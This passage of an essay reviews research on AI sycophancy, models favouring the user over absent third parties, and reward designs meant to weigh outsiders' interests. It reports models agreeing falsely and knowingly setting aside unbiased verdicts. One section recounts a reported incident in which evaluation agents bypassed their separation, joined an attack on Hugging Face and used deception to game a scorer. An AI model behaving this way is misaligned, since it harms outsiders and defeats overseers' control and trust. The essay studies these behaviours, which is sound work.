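With equal deductions, the threshold is 50 per cent. If the deduction for a false "You" is three times as large, the threshold is 75 per cent, and a user who is 70 per cent likely to be right loses the bet. Judges might penalise a false "You" more heavily because a bet makes the friend's loss visible. Ben Natan and Tsur similarly speculate that human raters' guidance about fairness taught the models to overcompensate, but they leave this for later work.

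However, the structural explanation fits the opposite result just as well, since Gemini and GPT-4o behave as if their judges had overlooked the friend. We don't know what the four rewards penalised, so the bets are evidence against loyalty in two models but don't confirm the structural explanation in any of them.

To test whether the friend's loss was the cause, Ben Natan and Tsur also tried questions without a bet. The user either gave her own answer and asked "Am I right?", or gave a friend's answer and asked whether the friend was right. The lean against the user disappeared, and all four models were more likely to confirm the user's answer than the friend's, though for one model the difference was within the margin of error. This suggests that Claude and Mistral had reacted to the friend's loss. But these prompts contain only one answer, while the bet prompts contain two, and that difference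 could also affect the verdict. A cleaner comparison would show both answers every time and vary only whether there was a bet.

The sample is also smaller than it looks. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to zero, so repeating each prompt 50 times adds little information. The evidence effectively comes from 100 questions, and GPT-4o's lean is about six extra questions on which it wrongly favoured the user.

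### A profile of the user

Personal loyalty would require an assistant to recognise a particular user. Many assistants now can, because developers add a stored profile or earlier conversations to the user's message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects inappropriate agreement, which is agreeing with a claim that the model should have challenged. They generated 3,298 messages suited to 953 invented people and gave them to 14 models, varying the material placed before the message.

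| Material before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of that user | +6.97 |
| Profile of somebody else | Little change |
| Long conversation about science and coding | −1.45 |
| Long personal conversation, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of that user, then the science conversation | +2.42 |
| Profile of that user, then that user's own conversation | +3.53 |

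The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

If the models formed attachments to people they had talked to, a user's own past conversation should have a much larger effect than a stranger's. But the results for personal conversations without a profile differ by at most 0.85 points, even though some of the conversations came from a different person. They all increased inappropriate agreement by about 3 to 4 points compared with an equally long conversation about science. So most of the effect seems to come from the conversation being personal, not from whose it was. This may be because personal talk resembles the friendly exchanges in which people tend to agree.

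The effect of the matching profile is harder to interpret. Somebody else's profile had little effect, so the models were responding to facts about this particular user. But they had only a paragraph about her and no shared history, which is a poor basis for attachment. The paragraph indicates what she would like to hear, which is consistent with approval-seeking. It may also make her claim more believable, as a doubtful claim about hospital routine would be if she were described as a nurse.

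Two further results fit approval-seeking better than loyalty. Without any added material, the models agreed inappropriately with users who seemed unwilling to be challenged 34.2 per cent of the time, and with those who seemed most open to it 14.0 per cent. A loyal adviser might speak more gently to a stubborn user, but would have just as much reason to correct her. The matching profile also had almost the same average effect on high-consequence claims as on medium-consequence ones, whereas a loyal adviser should be more careful when a mistake would do the user more harm.

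These results don't show that the models wanted approval, because avoiding conflict would produce much the same pattern. *Gotta Catch them all* warns that two models with the same sycophancy score may differ in this way, and that the same remedy may not work for both.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe this experiment as a stress test with invented profiles, so it doesn't show how often real assistants with memory go wrong. The results also combine claims about other people with claims about facts, the user's own work and the nature of AI. They show that a profile makes a model agree more with Ana, but not how often Ben suffers as a result.

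### The same argument from the user and from nobody in particular

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions in subjects such as logic and medicine. It paired each model's answer with another model's reasoning for a different answer. The first model was right in roughly half the pairs. That model then received the opposing reasoning either as a follow-up message from the user or in a new prompt that put the two answers side by side and asked which was more accurate.

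On average, the models adopted the opposing answer 56.1 per cent of the time when it came from the user, and 43.6 per cent of the time when they compared the two answers side by side. When their original answer was correct, they abandoned it in about 45 per cent of cases after the user's follow-up and about 31 per cent in the side-by-side comparison. Seven of the eight models switched more often when the opposing answer came from the user. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which switched 37.6 per cent of the time after the follow-up and 46.1 per cent in the comparison.

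The gap looks like deference to the user, since the reasoning was the same in both cases, but it could also come from a habit of giving way to any objection, no matter whose it is. The user in this follow-up only asks the model to assess the reasoning and never endorses it, and the follow-up comes after the model has already answered.

Kim and Khashabi also tried shorter follow-ups, which help to separate these possibilities.

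| How the opposing answer reached the model | Share of cases in which the model adopted it |
|---|---|
| Side by side with its own answer, with full reasoning | 43.6% |
| Follow-up asking it to assess the full reasoning | 56.1% |
| Follow-up asking it to assess the bare answer | 24.1% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8% |
| "The answer should be C." | 84.5% |

The third and fourth rows describe follow-ups that give no reasons. In the fourth, the user presents the answer as her own view, and the models adopt it more than twice as often as in the third. Part of the increase may come from the words "Are you sure?", which cast doubt on the model's first answer regardless of who holds the second. The last row is harder to interpret, because a model could take "The answer should be C" as an instruction.

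Someone checking an answer about medicine presumably wants the right one, so a loyal model would defend a correct answer. Approval-seeking or a habit of conceding would explain giving way to a bare assertion much better than loyalty would. The structural explanation is compatible with either, since a rater who believes the wrong answer may well reward the concession. But nobody else loses anything in these questions, and the researchers simulated the users' replies from fixed templates, so the results are more about deference to the user than harm to outsiders.

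### Both accounts in one prompt

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested disputes in which someone else does lose if the model sides with the user. They wrote 60 disputes over matters such as shared flats, loans and inheritances, and included both parties' accounts in every prompt. They varied only the order of the accounts and which one was labelled "my side". The model had to answer "You" or "Them". Because it had both accounts, it couldn't favour the user just from hearing one side, as an assistant can when Ana describes her quarrel with Ben.

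The "my side" label strongly affected which party the models favoured. Moving it to a given party raised the log-odds in that party's favour by an average of 9.34 in GPT-4.1 and 16.10 in Qwen2.5-7B. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise find a dispute evenly balanced, and half the shift falls on each side of even odds, the label would give the user about a 99 per cent chance of winning. Qwen favoured the user's side in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 did so in most, but leaned against the user in a minority.

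This is stronger evidence of partiality than the perspective swap. It also contrasts with Isley and colleagues' finding that the newest models judged "I" and "Person A" about equally. The models here are older, and a model may show partiality when it has to choose between two people that it doesn't show when judging one person's conduct.

A weakness of this design is that the user's side always corresponds to the answer "You", so a model that tends to produce that word would seem to favour the user. The bet experiment has the same problem. Researchers could avoid it by assigning each party a random number and asking the model to answer with a number.

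The researchers then told the models not to be sycophantic or biased towards the user. Qwen still strongly favoured her, but GPT-4.1 became biased towards the other party by 5.94 logits. A fixed habit of answering "You" can't explain this reversal. Loyalty doesn't explain it well either, because a loyal model might honour the user's request for fairness but would have no reason to turn against her.

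The reversal also suggests another reason for Claude's and Mistral's overcorrection in the bets. If a one-line instruction can make GPT-4.1 disfavour the user, training against flattery might have had a similar effect on those models. They could then have disfavoured the user without giving any weight to the friend's loss.

In another experiment, Christian and Mazor showed each model the verdict a fresh copy of it would give if the labels were only "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 followed this verdict 83 per cent of the time when it favoured the user and 76 per cent when it didn't. For Qwen, the figures were 94 and 89 per cent. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they set aside an unbiased answer they had been given. But the prompt still contained the "my side" label, so the same habit could have affected the final answer. The result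 shows that the lean towards the user can persist despite contrary advice, but this might happen whether the lean is a habit or an aim.

### Agreement and praise inside the model

Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for praise and false agreement in a model's internal activity. They also measured how much steering a model along one direction changed the other behaviours.

In Qwen3-30B, steering along the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 16.6 points across layers. The largest average effect on another behaviour was 1.0 point. Steering was less selective in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

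The researchers could still steer each behaviour after removing the directions for the others from the model's activity. In the early layers, removing the direction for either false or correct agreement made the other harder to detect, so the two partly relied on a common signal that praise didn't depend on.

The shared component therefore covers agreement but not praise, although both could still come from a broader aim. The evidence from more realistic conversations is much more about agreement than praise, because the available benchmarks aren't designed to elicit flattery.

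For Ben's case, researchers could look for a direction that, when the model judges bets, separates verdicts biased towards the user from fair ones. They could then suppress it while the model writes letters or negotiates a price. If the letters and negotiations also became fairer, that would suggest a general disposition to favour the user. If the model had learned a separate habit for each task, there would be no reason to expect this effect, especially between tasks that share little wording. The experiment couldn't distinguish approval-seeking from loyalty, because either could be the general disposition.

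### Agents with no user to please

AI agents carry out long tasks on a computer, and an automatic scorer may be the only check on their work. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation scored this way, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

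The agents had no user like Ana whose side they could take. Hugging Face was an outsider, and harm to it didn't affect the score. The agents recognised in their recorded reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task, but they joined it anyway. An AI system can therefore disregard outsiders without being partial to a user, so an assistant ignoring Ben's interests isn't by itself evidence that it is loyal to Ana.

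The incident also resembles reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it, in which beliefs about the grader guide behaviour. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers that would have passed. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, so they put great effort into deception to pass a check that didn't exist.

Pursuit of a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. METR also found that they were generally inclined to help "peers", and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Many had little left to lose, but this still looks like partiality towards fellow agents.

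METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. The scores came from an evaluation, and the agents' earlier training may have rewarded something different. The case therefore supports the claim that a system can neglect people its score leaves out, but it doesn't show that a conversation-scoped reward caused the neglect, or that chat assistants treat outsiders the same way.

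### Experiments that are still missing

The most direct test would be to take several copies of one model after supervised fine-tuning and train them on the same requests for letters, varying only whether the reward includes an outsider's rating. No published experiment appears to have done this for disputes like Ana's.

| Reward | What the structural explanation predicts |
|---|---|
| The sender's rating | More letters that favour the sender |
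| The sender's and the recipient's ratings | Much less favouring of the sender |
| The sender's rating and recipients' ratings shuffled among letters | About as much favouring as with the sender's rating alone |
| The recipient's rating only | More letters that favour the recipient |

The shuffled ratings would test whether any improvement came from the recipient's judgement or just from adding a second score. The copy trained only on recipients' ratings would test whether the model favours whoever rates it or favours the user regardless of who does the rating. If that copy still favoured the user, the researchers would have reason to look for the cause in earlier training.

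The formula for the ideal policy would make the predictions more exact. The researchers could use it to calculate in advance how common one-sided letters should become, given the original model's letters and their ratings. If one-sided letters became much more common than that, the excess would need a further explanation, such as generalisation from one kind of letter to another.

Even a perfect match with these predictions would show only what selected the partiality, not what the model had learned. To find out what it had learned, the researchers could give the trained copies unfamiliar tasks, such as dividing a restaurant bill or swapping work shifts. Habits specific to letters should have little effect on these tasks. A general disposition to favour the user should show up in new ways, and a loyal model should favour the user's real interests even when she would prefer something else.

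Testing for loyalty to a particular person requires a separate experiment, in which Ben opens a chat about the deposit with a model that remembers helping Ana in several disputes. In a control condition, the model has an equally long history of helping someone uninvolved in the deposit dispute. If it treats Ben worse only when it remembers Ana, attachment to her becomes a serious possibility. But a model in the professional role might also hold back, to protect Ana's confidences. The researchers would therefore need to include requests that a discreet model and a loyal one would answer differently, such as whether a receipt Ben uploaded proves he paid for the repair. A discreet model could confirm that it does without revealing anything Ana said, while a model loyal to Ana would have a reason to cast doubt on it.

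## What would put absent people's interests into the reward?

Ana's rating leaves out what happens after the conversation and what happens to Ben. A developer can change the reward to include either, but most proposals deal with one much better than the other.

| Change to the reward | Does it count later effects on Ana? | Does it count effects on Ben? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Ana again later, or track her well-being | Yes | Only if his loss comes back to her |
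| Subtract an estimate of other people's losses | No | Yes, if the estimate is right |
| Ask raters to judge as Ben would | No | Only harms that show in the text |
| Reward the same verdict whichever side tells the story | No | Yes, in verdicts |
| Prefer answers that simulated versions of the people involved would accept | No | Yes, if the simulation resembles him |

### Asking Ana later

A developer can score a whole conversation instead of each answer, ask for a rating once the user knows how things turned out, or follow the user's well-being for weeks. *Position* calls on companies to offer at least one opt-in mode that they optimise for long-term well-being, using outcomes such as reduced regret and progress towards the user's goals. It doesn't report a trial of such a mode.

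In the deposit example, the one-sided letter pleased Ana 0.2 more than the fair one and left Ben worse off by 1. Suppose the developer asks Ana for her rating a month later. If she and Ben still share the flat, his resentment might lower her rating of the one-sided letter by half of his loss, from 0.8 to 0.3, which is below the 0.6 for the fair letter. At β = 0.1, training would then reduce the odds of the one-sided letter against the fair one from 1:3 to about 1:60.

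Suppose instead that Ben has moved to another city and pays because he can't face a dispute. He loses the same amount as before, but his loss doesn't affect Ana, so she still gives the one-sided letter 0.8, and training raises its odds to about 5 to 2.

The share of Ben's loss that comes back to Ana therefore has the same effect as the weight *w* on his loss, which had to reach 0.2 before the one-sided letter lost its advantage. But nobody chooses this share, and it is large for people who can retaliate or whom the user will keep seeing, and close to zero for strangers and people who never find out what happened. A longer horizon could easily protect a landlord with a lawyer better than it protects a former lodger.

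Ben might also benefit in less direct ways. If one score covers the whole conversation and Ana pastes in his reply, whoever judges the conversation sees part of his account. A measure of Ana's well-being might give his interests some weight, since *Position* cites research linking attention to others with higher well-being. But Ana decides what to paste, and that general link doesn't mean that one unfair letter will make her unhappy.

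The main technical difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which earlier answer led to a later outcome. A month later, Ana's mood depends on the letter, Ben's temper and much else. *Position* warns that feedback becomes sparse and noisy as the horizon grows, and that training shifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement. It treats whose interests count as a separate choice from the horizon, and suggests adding constraints on harm to other people.

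### Giving Ben's loss a weight

A more direct approach adds other people's welfare to the score. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) tried this with reinforcement learning agents in small grid worlds. They wanted to prevent harmful side effects, consequences that an agent's objective leaves out.

Other researchers have tried to prevent side effects by penalising any large impact on the environment. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, find such penalties promising for some kinds of side effect but say important challenges remain. A penalty of this kind would suit Ana's case badly, because any letter that recovers her deposit has a large impact on Ben, whether or not the letter is fair.

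Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead reward the agent according to how well others can do afterwards. When the agent finishes its task, its reward is

α₁ r₁(s, a, s′) + γ α₂ Σ P(V) V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward for taking action a in situation s and arriving at s′. V(s′) is an estimate of how well somebody else will do from s′ onward, P(V) is the probability that this estimate is correct, and the sum runs over the possible estimates. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The researchers call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". If α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else. Because V estimates future outcomes, the extra term covers later effects on other people as well as immediate ones.

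In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box in a workshop with only one key. The second agent followed fixed rules, while the first learned what to do. The table shows the results with α₁ at 1.

| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
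| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Waits and lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second 90, so a weight of just over 1/90 on the second agent's points is enough to make the first return it. Any larger weight gives the same combined total, although above 1 the first agent gives up 8 points so that the second can gain 8. So the exact weight matters little when one side has far more at stake. It matters more in Ana and Ben's quarrel over money, because what one gains the other mostly loses.

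A second example shows that too much concern for one person can restrict others. Three agents are walking to an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. If the first agent gives the owner's interests a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. If the weight is 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces the third agent to take the longer route. An assistant that cared this much about Ben might interfere with other people on his behalf.

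One variant of the reward lowers the agent's score if another person ends up worse off than at the start, but doesn't raise it if they end up better off. The assistant would then have no pressure to do Ben favours at Ana's expense. However, if Ben is wrongly keeping Ana's money, even a fair letter would leave him worse off. The reward would have to compare his outcome with what he is entitled to, which he and Ana disagree about.

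Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues gave their agents estimates of other people's welfare, and acknowledge that they did not address how to obtain realistic ones. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) offers one method, in which the agent estimates another's reward by imagining itself in the other's position. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that this assumes the two value at least some of the same things. An assistant could guess that Ben wants to keep his money, but not that he would pay twice the deposit to stop his mother hearing about his debts.

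A model may also learn to lower the estimate of harm without reducing the harm itself. Suppose an AI judge estimates Ben's loss from the text of the letter, and polite wording leads it to estimate 0.2 when the true loss is 1. With *w* at 0.5, the fair letter scores 0.6, a blunt one-sided letter scores 0.3 and a polite one-sided letter scores 0.7, so training would favour the polite one-sided letter. A weight above 1 would make the fair letter score higher, but if the model found wording that brought the estimate down to zero, no weight would be high enough. A grid agent can sometimes avoid the penalty for harming others by never finishing its task, because the penalty comes only at the end.

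Even a perfect estimate wouldn't settle how much Ben should count. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, which makes it hard to choose suitable weights. They also warn that somebody could deliberately use these weights to make an agent harm others.

### Judging from Ben's side

An easier option is to tell human raters or AI judges to read the letter as if they were Ben. They would still have only Ana's account, so they couldn't tell that a letter left out the repair unless she had mentioned it. They might also imagine that Ben has a stronger case than he does, and mark down an honest letter.

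The real Ben knows about the repair, but he has money at stake. If the developer asked how much he liked the letter, he would give the highest score to one that dropped Ana's claim. It would be better to ask him whether the letter is accurate and whether it leaves out anything important. He could still lie, and the developer would need Ana's permission to contact him about her chat.

A developer could also turn the perspective-swap test into a reward. The model would score well only if it faulted the same person in both versions of a dispute, so it would get no reward for siding with whoever asks.

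This requires a second account, and for most real quarrels the developer has only one. Another model could write the missing account, as GPT-4o did for *ELEPHANT*, but its additions might change even a fair judge's verdict. A model could also be consistent but unfair. If it always sided with the person claiming money, it would reach the same verdict from either account, and it would be wrong whenever that person was owed nothing.

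Letters raise a further problem, because a letter written for Ana should differ from one written for Ben. The developer could reasonably require both letters to agree on who paid for the repair, but not to ask for the same outcome.

### Simulated stakeholders with a veto

The most developed of these proposals for chatbots is pluralistic preference optimisation, or PlurPO. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, suggest that models side with users partly because training centres on the user and neglects other people. Their method has the model represent those people itself:

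1. A frozen copy of the model reads a request and picks the three most relevant people besides the user. For someone who wants AI to write their conference reviews, it chose the papers' authors, the conference official handling them and the user's partner.
2. The model in training writes ten candidate answers. Some are ordinary answers, some take the standpoint of one of the three people, and some respond to a version of the request that the model has first rewritten from another person's point of view.
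3. The frozen copy decides whether each answer endorses the user's action or pushes back. It then plays the user and the three other people in turn, and each of them accepts or vetoes that stance.
4. Training favours answers that everyone accepts over answers that anyone vetoes, using a variant of direct preference optimisation.

The researchers repeated the process three times for their main model, Qwen3-8B. For each of four datasets, they trained a separate copy on 1,000 prompts and tested it on another 1,000. The table shows their main results, which cover models from four families.

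| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the model's and people's endorsement rates on requests for advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Endorses a stated intention to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Clears posters whom Reddit had condemned | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Clears both sides of the same quarrel | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The training data also reduced social sycophancy in a model four times the size, and PlurPO did not significantly reduce Qwen3-8B's ability to follow instructions.

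Two alternatives to PlurPO worked less well. The team trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to match the stance people had taken on the same requests for advice. Its endorsement rate was 89 per cent, compared with 83 per cent before training and 49 per cent with PlurPO. They trained another copy to stay neutral, but when a user admitted cheating on his girlfriend, its reply described his feelings as valid and didn't address whether he had done wrong. So training a model not to take sides may still leave the absent person's interests unrepresented.

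PlurPO also had drawbacks. On ordinary Reddit disputes, the trained Qwen model more often blamed posters the forum had cleared. On the swapped pairs, it condemned both sides about as often as it cleared both. Some trained models began to answer as if they were characters in the user's story, for example by describing their own hurt feelings. This happened in 27 per cent of answers to statements of harmful intent, and an extra round of training reduced it to 5 per cent.

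The researchers also suspect that the method goes too far if training continues. On requests for advice, Qwen3-8B's endorsement rate fell from 83 per cent after the first round to 70 after the second and 45 after the third, while people endorsed the user in slightly more than half of such cases. They chose the training settings by comparing the model's endorsement rate with the human rate on separate questions. The simulated people therefore determined the direction of training, but the human rate largely determined how far it went, so choosing that rate is another way of choosing *w*.

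The method has further weaknesses for Ben. His simulated counterpart is based on Ana's account and, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge, may reflect the model's stereotypes. It also reacts only to whether the answer endorses or challenges Ana, so it wouldn't object to a letter for leaving out the repair. The simulated user has a veto too, so a quarrel produces no training pairs if no candidate answer satisfies everyone, and the hardest disputes may be missing from the data.

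### The case for an assistant on Ana's side

All these methods assume that an assistant should give Ben more weight than it does now, but someone in a dispute may reasonably want an adviser on her side. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) argue that an assistant should put its user's interests first, much as a doctor or lawyer does. They are mainly worried about assistants that serve the company providing them, for instance by steering shoppers towards products that earn the company money. They argue that users would trust a loyal assistant, share more information with it and so get better help.

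*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* draws on the law and ethics of trusted advisers to support this view. Under the duty of loyalty it describes, a developer may not put its own interests, or those of third parties, ahead of users' interests. Read literally, that could rule out giving Ben's interests much weight. But the developer owes this duty to each user who relies on its assistant, and Ben may be one of them. The paper leaves conflicts between users to later work.

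The law also limits what an assistant that favors Ana can do for her. It can't forge a receipt or threaten Ben with violence without exposing her, and possibly the developer, to legal trouble. When the assistant stays within the law, Ben can answer the letter, find his own adviser and, if necessary, go to court.

An assistant that weighs everyone's interests may also weigh them wrongly. Having heard only from Ana, it might tone down a valid claim or refuse to write the letter, and Ben would then keep money he owes. An openly partial assistant leaves the judging to somebody who can hear both sides. It is also easier for Ana to monitor, because if an assistant may act against her wishes to benefit others, she will find it harder to tell whether they include the company's business partners.

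Stuart Russell presents the opposing case in *Human Compatible* (2019). The economist Robin Hanson quotes it at length in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias. Russell imagines a robot, Robbie, that attends only to the preferences of its owner, Harriet. If Harriet doesn't care about other people, Robbie might steal for her, and holding her liable would only lead it to steal undetectably. Even if we could prevent the crimes, Robbie would find countless legal ways to benefit her at other people's expense, such as jumping queues. Russell argues that this behavior becomes intolerable on a large scale. People seldom exploit such loopholes, he says, because they understand the moral principles behind the rules or aren't clever enough to find the gaps.

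Aguirre and colleagues discuss another of Russell's examples, in which a user has accidentally arranged two dinners for the same evening, an anniversary dinner with his wife and one with the secretary-general. His assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a truly loyal assistant would reflect the user's own manners and concern for others. An advanced assistant could learn from his decisions how much weight to give other people, or let him set it himself, subject to a required minimum. It could also ask him to reconsider before doing something that seemed to conflict with his values. They concede that none of this would stop a user who doesn't care about others.

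In the first part of their answer, the assistant learns from Ana, so it gives Ben only as much consideration as she would. The second part, a required minimum, protects him even when she is furious, but an assistant that follows it is no longer acting purely out of loyalty to her. Russell also accepts a mixture of loyalty and concern for others. He thinks nobody would buy a robot that cared equally about everyone, so Robbie will need some particular loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid. The disagreement is therefore over how much partiality to allow.

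Hanson objects in his review that any extra weight on Harriet could still lead Robbie to steal for her. He also argues that Russell imagines only Harriet having an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, he says, the robots would watch for violations and work together to discourage them. This is a fairly good reply for the deposit letter, because Ben knows that he paid for the repair and an assistant could help him say so.

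The argument is less convincing where people have unequal access to assistants. Ben may have no assistant, or a weaker one. A letting agency may use its assistant against hundreds of tenants and learn from every case, while each tenant argues about a deposit once or twice in a lifetime. If loyalty also depended on price, as Russell suggests it might, the people who could pay most would have the most loyal assistants.

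Ben's right to go to court also does little about small losses. If a misleading letter costs him £20, he won't spend £100 and several evenings contesting it.

The comparison with lawyers also supports some protection for outsiders. Professional rules generally forbid lawyers from lying to the other side, so an assistant with similar duties couldn't invent a promise by Ben. It might still leave out the repair, since a lawyer usually needn't volunteer facts that help an opponent. That makes sense when the opponent can find and present those facts, but less sense when the opponent is a tired flatmate with no adviser.

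A developer who accepted these replies would still have to keep its users. Participants in the *Science* experiments were more willing to return to the chatbot that approved of them, so a company that gave Ben's interests more weight could lose Ana to a more flattering rival. The opt-in mode in *Position* reduces this risk by letting Ana choose whether the assistant carries out her requests, thinks with her or challenges her, and she could always overrule it. That is sensible when only her well-being is at stake, but it leaves Ben's protection to Ana, who is angry with him. A minimum standard for every company would remove much of the competitive pressure, though Ana could still run an open-weight model that didn't meet it.

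### Notice and redress outside training

Ben needs a different kind of protection when an assistant acts as well as writes. Suppose Ana's assistant submits a claim against him on the website of the scheme that holds the deposit. Even a well-trained model will sometimes get such a claim wrong, and Ben can't correct the mistake if he doesn't know about it.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined how well public documents explain what happens in such cases. They read 63 papers, technical guides and other sources about AI agents and recorded which functions each one clearly described.

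| Function | Sources that clearly described it |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A check before consequential actions | 6 |
| A way to undo or compensate for an action | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge an action | 1 |

Only one source clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was about AI design in general, not a particular agent. Nearly half the sources acknowledged that agents affect other people, but hardly any explained what those people could do about it. The figures don't show how often working systems lack such protections, because Shi and DiFranzo chose sources with plenty of technical detail, relied mainly on one coder, and could not see controls that companies keep private.

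Shi and DiFranzo propose tracing each action from the permission that allowed it to the point where someone can challenge it. Before submitting the claim, the assistant would show Ana what it says and how it would affect Ben. Ben would then receive a notice with a reference number, the name of the responsible organisation and instructions for requesting a correction. He wouldn't need to see the whole chat. Shi and DiFranzo warn that fuller records can increase surveillance, and they recommend giving each person only the part they need.

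A mistaken deposit claim is easier to reverse than an email to Ben's employer about his debts. The deposit scheme can withdraw the claim, but the employer will still know about the debts. Notice is also harder to arrange when Ana copies a letter from a chat and sends it herself. The developer doesn't know whether she sent it or to whom, and she can delete any label saying that an assistant wrote it.

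If Ben can file a correction, the developer gets an outsider's own account of what went wrong, which Ana's ratings don't contain. The developer could use such accounts to check its estimates of outsiders' losses, but it would have to allow for false complaints and for the many people who never notice that they have lost anything.
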